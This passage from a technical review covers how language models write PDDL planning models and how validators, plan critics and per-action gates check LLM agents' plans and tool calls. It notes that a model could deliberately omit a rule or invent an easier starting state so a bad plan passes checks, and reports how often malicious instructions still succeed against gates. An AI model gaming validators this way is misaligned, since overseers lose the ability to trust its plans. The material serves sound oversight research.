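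The overseer also loses protection against deception when the language model writes the domain file, rather than a trusted source. The model can make a bad plan pass validation by leaving out a rule, and the overseer cannot tell from the file whether the omission was deliberate.

### Where a domain model can come from

People who know a domain can correct a draft model of it. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write 41 actions for three domains: a household robot, Logistics and Tyreworld, which is about changing tyres. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and kept a list of the predicates it introduced. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because an early action may depend on a predicate introduced only in a later one.

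Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the result. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 misdescribed the world, for example by letting the robot pick up an object that had others stacked on top of it. GPT-4 corrected all 56 after receiving 59 messages in ordinary language, such as one pointing out that mashed food can no longer be picked up. With the corrected files, Fast Downward found plans for 95 per cent of the household tasks and all the Logistics tasks. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it succeeded on 15 per cent of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks.

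This method needs reviewers who know the work and have time to check every action. They don't have to read PDDL, because a language model can translate the file into plain language. The method can't detect mistakes that every reviewer misses. Because the planner used the corrected files, any such mistake would have carried over into the plans.

Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), in *NL2Plan*, used no reviewers and gave GPT-4 only a few sentences of text. GPT-4 listed the types of object, arranged them in a hierarchy, listed the actions, wrote them in PDDL and wrote the problem file. A planner then searched for a plan. The system solved 10 of 15 tasks, while GPT-4 planning directly solved 2. Of the five tasks it failed, the system reported finding no plan for two and returned invalid plans for three.

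Some of the domain files had flaws that easy tasks did not reveal. In the Tyreworld file, lowering a car required a spare jack, when it should have freed the jack under the car. The easy task did not involve lowering a car, so the planner solved it anyway. Another instance of GPT-4 had reviewed each action, but 21.1 per cent of its advice was wrong.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) also starts from text, but works like a coding agent. The language model creates and edits the two PDDL files, can run VAL and Fast Downward at any point, and has up to 50 rounds to finish. It can also call a plan critic, a second language model that receives the task description and the finished plan but not the files, so that they can't influence its assessment. In one domain, a robot moves rings between pegs, and the draft files often let it take a ring from underneath another. The critic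 can detect this error in the plan. But if the description omits a local rule, for instance that a particular bed is reserved for infectious patients, neither language model has access to it.

Recordings of real work can supply rules that a description leaves out. *UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. A program picked out the frames where the picture changed, and a vision-language model described each change as an action with preconditions and effects, producing one small domain file per video. A language model then wrote five test problems for each file, and a planner had to solve at least three. Another language model checked the plan for the hardest solvable problem against common sense.

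Small files from different videos do not fit together, because they may use different names for the same fact. Ye and colleagues therefore merged 40 of the files, combining predicates and actions with the same meaning. Plans from the merged file succeeded on 85 per cent of 100 new tasks. When the planner instead used only the most similar small file for each task, 19 per cent succeeded, although these files had perfect scores for syntax and solvability.

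Recordings of successful work do not show what is forbidden. If the staff in the videos only moved patients into clean beds, transfers to dirty beds may be forbidden, or the situation may never have come up.

Trying actions out can settle such questions. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, gave their system the names of the actions and the types of their arguments, then let it act. One round works as follows:

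1. A language model proposes a plan, and the system carries it out until an action fails or the plan ends.
2. The language model guesses what went wrong and proposes preconditions and effects for all the actions.
3. The system updates a score for each proposed condition. The score starts at 1, loses a fifth of its value each round and regains 0.2 if the language model proposes the condition again. It falls further if the language model proposes the opposite.
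4. The system draws a new domain file at random, using the scores as probabilities, and asks a planner for a plan.

The system stops when a plan reaches the goal. In ALFRED, a simulated household, it completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 37 per cent for Claude 3.7 planning directly. Domain files that Claude wrote in a single attempt scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference file, but planning with them completed no tasks. In a test with a real robot arm and blocks, the system recovered every rule after 9.3 actions on average.

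This method needs an environment where attempts can fail safely and the starting state can be restored, so it can't be used on a ward with patients in it. Learning stops at the first success, so rules that did not matter for that goal may still be wrong. The method can also miss effects that cause no failure. For example, a transfer can succeed but leave a dirty bed behind, and the system would discover that effect only if the goal required a clean bed and something checked for it.

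### What the tests of a draft can detect

Researchers use four main tests to judge a generated domain model.

| Test | What it needs | Error it can detect | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the file | A parser | An undeclared predicate | Any false rule in correct syntax |
| Ask a planner for plans | Sample tasks | An action that can never happen | The ward's missing effect |
| Run reference plans in the draft | Plans known to work | A precondition that is too strict | The ward's missing effect |
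| Run the draft's plans in a reference model | A trusted model or simulator | The ward's missing effect | A precondition that is too strict |

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the last test forward validation and the one before it inverse validation in *SPAR*, a study of domain files for drones. The ward example shows why the two tests catch different errors. The reference plan cleans bed B, transfers Ann and cleans bed A. All three actions are possible in the faulty draft and the goal holds at the end, so the draft passes inverse validation. Forward validation runs the draft's own two-action plan in the reference model. The draft fails this test because bed A is dirty at the end.

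Another draft might have all the right effects but let patients move only if the bed they are leaving is clean. Ann can still move, and every plan that is valid in this draft also works in the reference model, so forward validation finds nothing wrong. But if Bob is in a dirty bed and another bed is free and clean, the reference plan is a single transfer. That transfer is invalid in the draft, so inverse validation exposes the mistake.

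In any basic domain whose preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, never false, inverse validation cannot detect the faults in a draft that merely lacks some deletions or preconditions, however many plans one runs. At each point in a reference plan, the draft's state contains all the facts of the reference state and perhaps some extra ones, so every action remains possible and the goal is satisfied. By the same reasoning in reverse, forward validation cannot detect the faults in a draft that has only extra preconditions, extra deletions or missing additions.

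Checking that a planner can solve the generated files is a poor substitute for testing whether reference plans run in those files, or whether their plans run in the reference files. In these domains, removing a precondition never makes a solvable task unsolvable, so a repair loop that checks only for solvability can push a language model towards rules that are too lenient. Huang and colleagues generated files for 30 drone domains and tested them on 270 tasks. With their best method, a planner found plans for 95.19 per cent of the tasks. Reference plans consistently ran in the generated files more often than the reverse, which suggests that the generated files were mostly too lenient. Prompting the language models to reason step by step made more tasks solvable but slightly lowered the scores on both tests.

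Forward and inverse validation both need a ground truth, and a field without a domain model has no reference model to compare a draft with. For inverse validation, recorded sequences of actions that staff have carried out successfully can serve as reference plans. The reference model is harder to replace in forward validation, because a new plan may combine actions in a way nobody has tried, and then only a simulator, a trial or an expert's judgement can show what would happen.

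### How often plans fail outside the draft

*LAPI(S)2*, a 2026 ICAPS paper by Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, demonstrates a system that writes PDDL domain and problem files from text. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 140 tasks from seven competition domains. On average, 100 per cent of tasks had a plan that passed the checks in the generated domain model, and 73 per cent had a plan that also ran in a simulator of the reference domain. The second figure ranged from 35 per cent in Storage to 90 per cent in Blocksworld, Barman and Grippers.

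The 73 per cent comes from a version of the system that received feedback from the ground-truth simulator while revising its drafts, so a user without a simulator should not expect the same result. Every version without this feedback scored zero. These zeros probably exaggerate the problem, however. LLM+P, the pipeline in which a language model writes only the problem file, also scored zero even though it used the reference domain files, so wrong rules can't explain its score. A language model had to translate names in the generated files into the simulator's names, and mismatched names or arguments may account for many of the failures.

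The PDDLCoder results are easier to interpret because Laule and colleagues kept the test environments separate while the system wrote its files, then ran the finished plans in them. The table covers 106 tasks from four domains.

| Language model | Tasks with a plan valid in the draft | Plans that worked in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 104 | 95 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, no plan critic | 101 | 73 |
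| Gemma 4 31B | 96 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 60 | 11 |

With DeepSeek and the critic, 9 of the 104 plans (about 9 per cent) failed. Without the critic, 28 per cent failed, and with Qwen, 82 per cent failed. The reliability of a validator's verdict therefore depends heavily on which language model wrote the domain file. A few failures may come from the language model that translated plans into the environment's actions, since only 98.1 per cent of plans from the correct files still worked after translation.

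The full system solved 89.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 74.5 per cent when DeepSeek planned directly and 45.3 per cent for NL2Plan. Without the plan critic, which compares plans with the description, the system solved 68.9 per cent, fewer than DeepSeek did by planning directly. Laule and colleagues ran each set-up once. Three of the four domains are well-known planning problems, which language models may have seen in training.

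*ALPSBench*, by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, avoids familiar domains by using 24 new ones written by hand. Nine language models received descriptions of the types and predicates and had to write the actions. The better models produced files that nearly always parsed. But on the 16 easy and medium domains, no model wrote more than five files that agreed with the reference, meaning that up to 100 plans for each of two tasks were valid when plans from either file were checked against the other. On the eight hard domains, no model reached agreement on more than 11 of 32 tasks. The most common fault was that a draft allowed plans the reference did not, usually because it lacked preconditions.

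The researchers also planted errors in correct actions and asked the language models to find them. Missing conditions were harder to find than added ones. Asked only whether an action had such an error, the models answered correctly 70.5 per cent of the time for missing conditions and 83.0 per cent for added ones. In 1,080 yes-or-no answers, they raised 189 false alarms and missed 50 real errors. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But a language model that reviews drafts is weakest at finding omissions, the kind of error that lets bad plans through.

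Another option is to generate many drafts and search for the best one. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, start with one draft and create several revisions, each in response to a different piece of feedback. The search continues from the most promising revision, judged mainly by how few reference plans fail in it.

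They used two kinds of feedback. One is VAL's report on a reference plan that fails in the draft. The other uses landmarks, which here are sets of actions. Every valid plan must include at least one action from each set. Cleaning bed A is a landmark of Ann's task because her transfer makes the bed dirty. The faulty draft's two-action plan doesn't include this cleaning, so landmark feedback would expose the missing effect, while VAL's reports on reference plans could not.

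Oswald and colleagues scored each draft by averaging the results of forward and inverse validation, though they use "forward" for what SPAR calls inverse. If *P* is a set of plans from the reference model and *P*′ a set of plans from the draft, the score for a task is

½ × (share of *P* valid in the draft + share of *P*′ valid in the reference model)

A score of 50 per cent can therefore mean that all the reference plans run in the draft but none of the draft's own plans works. With GPT-5-mini, the average score over eight domains rose from 54 per cent without feedback to 71 per cent with both kinds of feedback and search. This set-up achieved a perfect score at least once in every domain, but in only 34 of 160 runs overall. Search was often no better than choosing the next piece of feedback at random.

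All of this feedback came from the reference model. Without one, a user could not tell which of the 160 runs were perfect. The search also stops as soon as every reference plan passes, so the resulting draft can be too permissive. Landmarks may still be useful in a new field, because staff who could not write a domain file can often name an action that every plan must include.

### A procedure for someone without a trusted model

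It is best to collect the tests before anyone sees a draft, so that the draft does not influence them. Staff can supply action sequences that worked, plausible sequences that they know to be wrong, and actions that a certain kind of task always requires. For Ann, these could be the three-action plan, the plan that stops after the transfer, and the rule that somebody must clean a bed after a patient leaves it. The known wrong plans are a low-effort substitute for forward validation, since a good domain model has to reject them.

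A language model can draft the formal model, and a parser and a planner can find the obvious faults. As with problem files, repairs should make the draft match the description, not just make the task solvable. Musumeci and colleagues forbid changes to the initial state during repair, because a language model could otherwise remove an error by inventing an easier starting point.

Next, a person who knows the work should review every action by going through the facts it could affect and deciding whether the action makes each one true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. This is more likely to reveal omissions than reading the file from top to bottom. For `transfer`, the six facts are whether the patient is in the old bed, whether the patient is in the new one, whether each bed is free and whether each is clean. The reviewer must therefore decide how the transfer affects the cleanliness of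 the old bed, which the faulty draft skipped. The reviewer can use the same six facts to check the preconditions.

The amount of checking grows quickly with the size of the domain file. UniDomain's merged file has 61 actions and 78 predicates, or 4,758 action-predicate pairs. A program can remove the pairs that the object types rule out, and a second language model can help decide where to look first, but if it flags nothing in an action, that is not evidence that the action is correct. Somebody also has to check each task's initial state and goal, because even with a trusted domain file, Rosa and colleagues found problem files that passed every automatic check and still differed from the reference.

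After the review, the sequences that worked should pass and the wrong ones should fail. The sample tasks should use every action at least once, because NL2Plan's faulty jack went unnoticed until a task required it. It also helps to generate the shortest plans with a planner and show them to the staff, since a missing rule often opens a shortcut that the shortest plan is likely to use. On the ward, for example, an experienced nurse would probably notice that nobody cleans bed A.

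The last tests have to take place in the real world or in a simulator that somebody has compared with it. Staff could carry out a few plans with empty beds and, after each action, compare what they see with every fact that the domain model predicts. Checking only the goal would miss wrong predictions about other facts, which may matter for the next task. Being 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of plans fail requires 59 successful trials in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This assumes that the trials resemble the later tasks, so a new kind of task needs new trials.

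Once the domain model has passed its tests, the language model that writes plans should not be able to change it. When a plan fails on the ward, a person should approve the correction and rerun all the earlier tests. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, three of the corrections needed an extra message, two of them because GPT-4 had introduced a new error while fixing the old one.

### When to give up on PDDL

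Basic PDDL can't describe some kinds of work. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't represent time limits, quantities or costs, and that it assumes the robot can see everything relevant. Extensions of PDDL cover some of this, but they give a language model more ways to make mistakes and a reviewer more to understand. If an important fact is hidden until somebody acts, no domain file can establish it in advance, so the checks have to continue while the plan is carried out.

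Repeated corrections to the same action are another warning. If each trial on the ward reveals a new exception to `transfer`, the predicates probably leave out something that determines whether a transfer works, such as the equipment a patient needs. Adding a predicate may solve the problem. If the exceptions continue after several rounds, or if experienced staff can't agree on the rules, a person should judge each plan instead. This also takes less work than building a model for a task that comes up only a few times a year.

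If a trial is too dangerous and there is no simulator, forward validation is impossible, and the draft should be used only to help the person who approves the plan.

Many tasks that are hard to model fully still have a few rules that everyone accepts, and a short program can reject any plan that breaks them. On the ward, such a program could reject a plan that puts a patient in a bed recorded as occupied or dirty, even if nobody manages to describe the rest of the nurses' work in PDDL.

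## Checking the actions of an agent while it acts

A validator judges a finished plan before anything has happened. If a nurse from the next corridor then puts a new arrival into bed B, Ann's plan is still valid on paper but no longer works. A program can instead check each action just before someone carries it out:

```
repeat until the agent stops or its budget runs out:
    a := the action the agent proposes
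    s := the current state, read from a trusted source
    if the preconditions of a hold in s: carry out a
    otherwise: block a and tell the agent what is missing
```

An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as commands that read or change the ward's bed records. The loop would block Ann's transfer because bed B is now occupied. But it checks only the next action. If the agent cleaned bed B, transferred Ann and then stopped, both actions would pass and bed A would still be dirty. In Sokoban, the loop would let the agent trap a box in a corner, because the move is possible. A validator with the whole plan would catch both mistakes.

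### Looking, acting and mistakes that last

Sensing actions, such as looking up whether bed B is clean, only gather information, while state-changing actions, such as cleaning the bed, alter the world. Some checkers ignore sensing actions. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, a language model reviews only the calls that change something. Skipping read-only calls saves time, but reading can also do harm, such as when an agent opens the records of a patient unrelated to its task.

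When a state-changing action has an unmet precondition, a simulator usually returns an error and leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can try something else. In the real world, attempting such an action always has some effect. For example, a porter told to move Ann into a dirty bed can do so, and cleaning the bed afterwards does not undo her exposure.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied airline software tools that accept any well-formed request, even if the airline's written rules forbid it. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

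### Agents tested against hidden PDDL models

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) treated every unmet precondition as irreversible. They used eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks from each of five domains: Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics, assigning internet traffic to servers, and a hospital domain much like Ann's ward, with added rules for isolation and blocked beds. The shortest plans had 2 to 63 actions. The language models saw only English descriptions, while a hidden PDDL model determined which actions were possible.

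In the offline tests, a model returned a whole plan or declared the task unsolvable, while in the online tests it called one tool at a time. Seven tools gathered information, one carried out an action, and one ended the attempt. A malformed call produced an error message, but an impossible action ended the attempt at once. Four models tried all the tasks with six prompting strategies offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,200 offline and 600 online attempts. The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

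| Model | Offline, direct prompt | Offline, best prompt | Online, best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The agents checked the current state between one action and the next in only 7.3 per cent of cases, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks. Too few checks cannot fully explain the drop, since the offline planners did not check the state at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

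No agent design did better than ReAct, the simplest, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. One design added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. Impossible actions still ended 66 per cent of its attempts, compared with 67 per cent for ReAct. The critic received only the history that the agent already had and could not query the state. Its rejections also used up calls, so 15 per cent of attempts reached the call limit, compared with 0.6 per cent for ReAct.

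The models identified an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent. Offline, 13 of the 22 successes came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. Online, about nine in ten of the attempts that failed to identify the task as unsolvable ended with an impossible action, so an agent given an impossible request will often break a rule before it gives up. The models wrongly reported a solvable task as unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts.

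All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none was trained to reason at length, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current frontier agents would perform. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose these models because the prompting strategies and agent designs were made for models of this kind. They ran each combination only once, and no difference between prompts or agent designs was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The drop from offline to online is better supported, because it appeared in all four models and, with the results pooled, in all five domains.

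### Why acting should be no harder than planning first

The drop is surprising because an online agent can always copy what the same model does offline. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this with a simple construction:

1. The agent makes four sensing calls, for the overview, the objects, the rules for actions and the current state. Together these determine the whole task.
2. It writes a complete plan, exactly as it would offline, without acting.
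3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and declares the task finished. If it concluded offline that no plan exists, it declares that instead.

The simulator starts from the same state and follows the same rules as the offline validator, so a plan that is valid offline also works online. A plan of *n* actions needs *n* + 5 calls. The budget was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. Every successful offline plan fitted within this budget. For the longest task, the shortest plan needed 68 of the 189 calls allowed.

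The proof rules out the environment as the cause of the drop, but differences in how the task was presented may explain part of it. In one server task, for example, the offline description named the server that had to take all the traffic, whereas the online overview asked for traffic on one server "if possible".

The proof also assumes that the world is fully visible and predictable and changes only through the agent's actions. In such a world, an agent should write the whole plan and have VAL check it before acting. On a real ward, other people move patients while the agent is carrying out its plan, so the agent also needs a check before each action.

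Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that blocks impossible actions, as in the LLM-Modulo framework, but they did not test one. Their environment already runs VAL on the actions so far plus the proposed one, so it would only need a small change, which is to return the error to the agent instead of ending the attempt. They leave open whether agents would recover after seeing the error.

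### A simulator where mistakes cost nothing

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) presents PyPDDLEngine, a program that gives a model a PDDL simulator as seven tools. The model can use them to load a task, see the current facts, list the possible actions, carry out one action, return to the start, review its history and validate a complete plan. Mistakes such as impossible actions have no lasting consequences because the model can always start again.

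Claude Haiku 4.5 had three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld tasks. It solved 68 with the simulator and 65 when it wrote whole plans without the simulator, starting over whenever a validator rejected one. This difference of three tasks in a single run could easily be chance. The model used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task with the simulator as without it. Fast Downward solved 87 tasks.

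When using the simulator, the model also gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable, although it had found valid plans for four of them without the simulator. But with the simulator it solved four of the 15 tasks that Fast Downward could not finish in time, including one with a plan of 186 actions.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback. The simulator reports whether an action worked and whether the goal has been met, but not whether the model is getting closer to it. A failing software test, by contrast, often shows a programmer where the fault is. They suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, which would test this explanation. A gate that blocks impossible actions has the same limitation, since it does not show the agent which of the remaining actions lead toward the goal.

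### Acting when some facts are hidden

A robot in an unfamiliar house can either plan only as far as it can see, or guess the rest and plan all the way to the goal. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared these strategies using DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In the first set of 100 tasks, an agent had to fetch a coin from a named room, one of nine, without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some of the agents that guessed received statistics, such as that one room lay directly east of another in 86 per cent of the houses.

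The table averages the results for the three models when they wrote actions directly. All versions solved at least 99 per cent of the tasks. An attempt counts as failed if the simulator rejected an action.

| Strategy | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Guessing, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Guessing, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Without statistics, guessing saved less than one call per task and caused nearly three failures. With statistics, guessing saved about two calls but still caused far more failures than acting cautiously. In household tasks, where an agent had to find an object and move it to another room, Qwen averaged 0.14 failures and 5.9 calls when it acted cautiously, compared with 2.7 failures and 3.7 calls when it guessed.

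These failures did no damage because the simulator left the state unchanged. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing when reliable knowledge is available and errors are easy to undo, as with a wrong click on a familiar website. They recommend caution when errors could have serious consequences, as in a laboratory procedure, but they did not test either setting.

The models could also write PDDL files for a planner to solve. A cautious model then lists only what it has observed and sets an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room. A guessing model writes its guesses into the problem file as facts, because basic PDDL cannot mark them as uncertain. The models relied heavily on the statistics, and Gemini sometimes restored a likely connection after observing that it was absent. VAL would accept a plan based on such a file. The experiment used only accurate statistics, so the effect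 of misleading ones is unknown.

*Zero-Shot Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes PDDLego+, a system that extends its PDDL files after each observation. With o3-mini, it solved 86 per cent of navigation tasks and 38 per cent of household tasks, compared with 52 and 5 per cent for direct planning. In Huang and colleagues' household tasks, direct planning did better, solving 98 to 100 per cent, while writing PDDL solved 63 to 75 per cent with DeepSeek and 26 to 30 per cent with Qwen. Newer models may explain only part of the difference between the studies, because the tasks also differed.

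Hidden facts also make the closed-world assumption dangerous when checking each action. If a precondition is `(not (occupied bed-b))` and nobody has looked at the bed, the check passes. A safer check treats the fact as unknown and blocks the action until the agent has looked. LeanGuard, a system by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), refuses a call if the data for a rule is missing. In Reddy and colleagues' system, by contrast, a call goes ahead if one of the checks crashes. That avoids needless interruptions, but an overseer who wants a guarantee should have the system refuse the call.

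### Checking tool calls against written rules

Companies often have written rules for their staff but no PDDL domain file. Several systems from 2026 turn such rules into checks on an agent's tool calls. Many of their tests use τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers of an airline, an online shop and a phone company.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks for the airline. One reads the booking database and blocks a cancellation if the fare, timing, insurance or flown flights make it ineligible. With all four checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though nobody has repeated that test. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5 per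 cent of the time, so each check needs to be tested separately. In the online shop, the tools already enforced their own rules and the checks added little.

Soteria, the system of He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, checks both the plan and the calls. One of its airline rules requires that, before every cancellation, an earlier call has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any part of the same reservation. PDDL could express this by having the earlier check add a fact, which the cancellation then requires. The agent writes a plan with branches, such as "cancel if the booking is less than a day old, otherwise refuse". For every tool call in the plan, a program called Dafny tries to prove

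(what is known at this point) and (the condition for this branch) ⇒ (the tool's precondition)

Dafny also tries to prove that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. A monitor then checks each actual call, because the agent may depart from its plan. The next table shows what each part contributed on the 50 airline tasks. Success means finishing the task without breaking a rule.

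| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 violations | 32%, 27 violations |
| Verification added | 46%, 10 violations | 32%, 24 violations |
| Ready-made sub-plans added | 50%, 12 violations | 38%, 22 violations |
| Monitor added | 60%, 0 violations | 62%, 0 violations |

Verifying the plan did little by itself, because the agents did not always follow it. The monitor, however, cannot make the agent take a required action later. For example, one rule for file work requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and no check before the write can ensure that it does. Soteria therefore checks whether the plan includes the later step and, at the end, whether the agent took it.

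In tests of four models on 207 tasks, no violations occurred with Soteria. This was almost guaranteed, because the monitor blocks any action that breaks the rules used to define a violation. The success rates are more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 90.4 per cent of the shop tasks, compared with 46.5 per cent for the best alternative. Most of that gain must come from the plan's guidance, since violations had reduced the unguarded agent's success rate by only seven percentage points. In a third set of tasks, with files, documents and a command line, Opus completed 30.2 per cent unguarded, though often by breaking rules, and only 18.6 per cent with Soteria.

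A check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. The gates in *NOMOS* (2026) accept facts from tool results and from what the user has said, but never from the model's claims. On the ward, a gate would therefore ignore an agent's statement that bed B is clean until the bed record confirmed it. A customer's consent is harder to establish because it requires interpreting the conversation. A proof in Lean shows that LeanGuard's decision procedure applies the formal rules correctly, but the proof does not cover this interpretation, and a later audit found wrongly generated confirmations.

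The rules also need checking. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts them, a formal checker looks for gaps and conflicts, and an administrator reviews the result before anyone uses it.

### What agents do after a refusal

LeanGuard partly answers the question that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left open. Sankar and colleagues tested it with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. When the agents learned only that a call had not gone through, they later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5 per cent of cases. When they also learned which rule they had broken and received a hint, the figure was 9.1 per cent. Neither figure could reach 100 per cent, because some blocked actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, are never allowed.

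Explaining refusals also reduced pointless repetition, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9 per cent when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9 per cent when it explained its refusals. The difference between 72.7 and 70.9 per cent could be due to chance. These models are small, so stronger ones may recover from refusals more often.

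Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the one it refused. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the refusals, this search found a provably allowed alternative for 88 of the 252 calls with wrong argument values. The alternative usually sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on task success is unknown.

### What a formal model can cover in different kinds of work

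How much a check can do depends on whether someone can state an action's preconditions, its effects, or only that certain actions are forbidden.

| Kind of work | What people can state | Documented system |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse and robot work | Preconditions and effects, if sensors report the state | PSALM-V, on a robot arm with blocks |
| Household tasks | Preconditions and most effects, but many facts start hidden | PDDLego+, in simulation |
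| Travel booking | Limits on the itinerary, preconditions of a booking | Soteria, for airline reservations |
| Business procedures | Preconditions, required earlier steps, some effects | LeanGuard, for a shop and a phone company |
| Software and web use | Forbidden actions, preconditions of some tools | Soteria, for files and the command line |

Warehouse work fits PDDL most closely, because a pallet is in one place and a robot either can lift it or can't. But the robot may drop the pallet, and the model predicts only a successful lift. A program should therefore compare sensor readings with the predicted state both before and after each action. Many effects in a house are just as regular, but the agent has to use more of its actions to observe its surroundings.

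Before anyone pays for a trip, a program can check the whole itinerary against a budget and a timetable, and a wrong draft can be corrected without losing money. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a PDDL pipeline tested on this kind of trip planning, as well as on meetings and calendars. Prices and seat availability may have changed by the time of booking, so the program has to check them again. The airline's rules then determine whether a booking mistake can be undone.

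Business procedures suit these checks because their rules are already written down. He et al. spent a few hours on each of their three sets of tasks and produced 24 to 41 rules per set. However, the checks cover only rules about tool calls. In tests with malicious instructions, some attacks aimed to make the agent say something harmful rather than do it. In the customer-service and travel tasks, these attacks still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of cases with LeanGuard and 41.0 per cent without it.

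Software is the hardest to model because a single shell command can do almost anything. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it cannot determine their effects. In the same tests, its strictest settings let agents read but not change anything. Under these settings, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Legitimate success stayed almost the same on the phone company's tasks, which rarely required agents to change anything.

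Clicks on a screen pose a similar problem, since the same spot can hold "Back" on one page and "Pay now" on the next. The request that a click sends to the website is easier to check if the overseer can intercept it and knows what it does. Otherwise, the overseer can forbid certain sites and require a person's approval for payments and deletions.

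## What a valid plan can still get wrong

Even with an accurate domain model and a correct validator, a valid plan can do something that nobody on the ward would accept. Suppose the ward now has three beds. Ann is in bed A and Ben is in bed B, both clean, and bed C is free but dirty. The domain file also has an action for sending patients home:

```
(:action discharge
  :parameters (?p - patient ?b - bed)
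  :precondition (in ?p ?b)
  :effect (and (not (in ?p ?b))
               (is-free ?b) (not (is-clean ?b))))
```

The goal contains a single fact, `(in ann bed-b)`. The staff expect Ben to make room by moving to bed C, which takes four actions: clean C, transfer Ben, clean B, transfer Ann. Discharging Ben instead takes only three: discharge Ben, clean B, transfer Ann. Both plans are valid, and a planner that looks for the shortest one will discharge Ben.

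Nothing in the domain file is false, since a discharge does empty the bed. The nurse who wrote the goal left Ben out because it was obvious to her that he was still ill. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that matches people's wishes in ordinary situations can stop matching them once a system optimises for it.

### Adding what the goal leaves out

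The staff could add `(in ben bed-c)` to the goal, but this would rule out any other bed. The condition `(exists (?b - bed) (in ben ?b))` requires only that Ben is in some bed, which is closer to what they want, but not every planner supports it. Both versions cover only the final state. If the domain file also had an `admit` action, a plan could send Ben home, move Ann, readmit Ben to bed C and still satisfy either version.

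A constraint on the whole plan prevents this. In PDDL3 it could look like this:

```
(:constraints
  (always (exists (?b - bed) (in ben ?b))))
```

A validator that supports such constraints would reject any plan that discharges Ben, even for a moment. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studied how planners can handle the simplest of these constraints, which require a condition to stay false throughout the plan. A planner can discard every state in which the condition holds, but it may waste time on states from which every route leads to the condition. The paper's planner learns to recognise those states as it searches. In a large experiment, the paper's techniques often did better than simply discarding states or rewriting the constraint in ordinary PDDL.

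If the rule applies to every patient, a precondition is simpler. The `discharge` action could require `(fit-to-leave ?p)`, a fact that comes from the medical record and that no action can make true. This works in basic PDDL, and the staff have to think of the rule only once rather than for every task.

Action costs express a preference instead of a rule. If a discharge costs 100 and every other action costs 1, the plan that discharges Ben costs 102 and the one that moves him costs 4. A planner that finds the cheapest plan will move him. But the plan that discharges him is still valid, so VAL would accept it from a language model. Costs offer protection only if the overseer uses an optimal planner or rejects plans above a cost limit.

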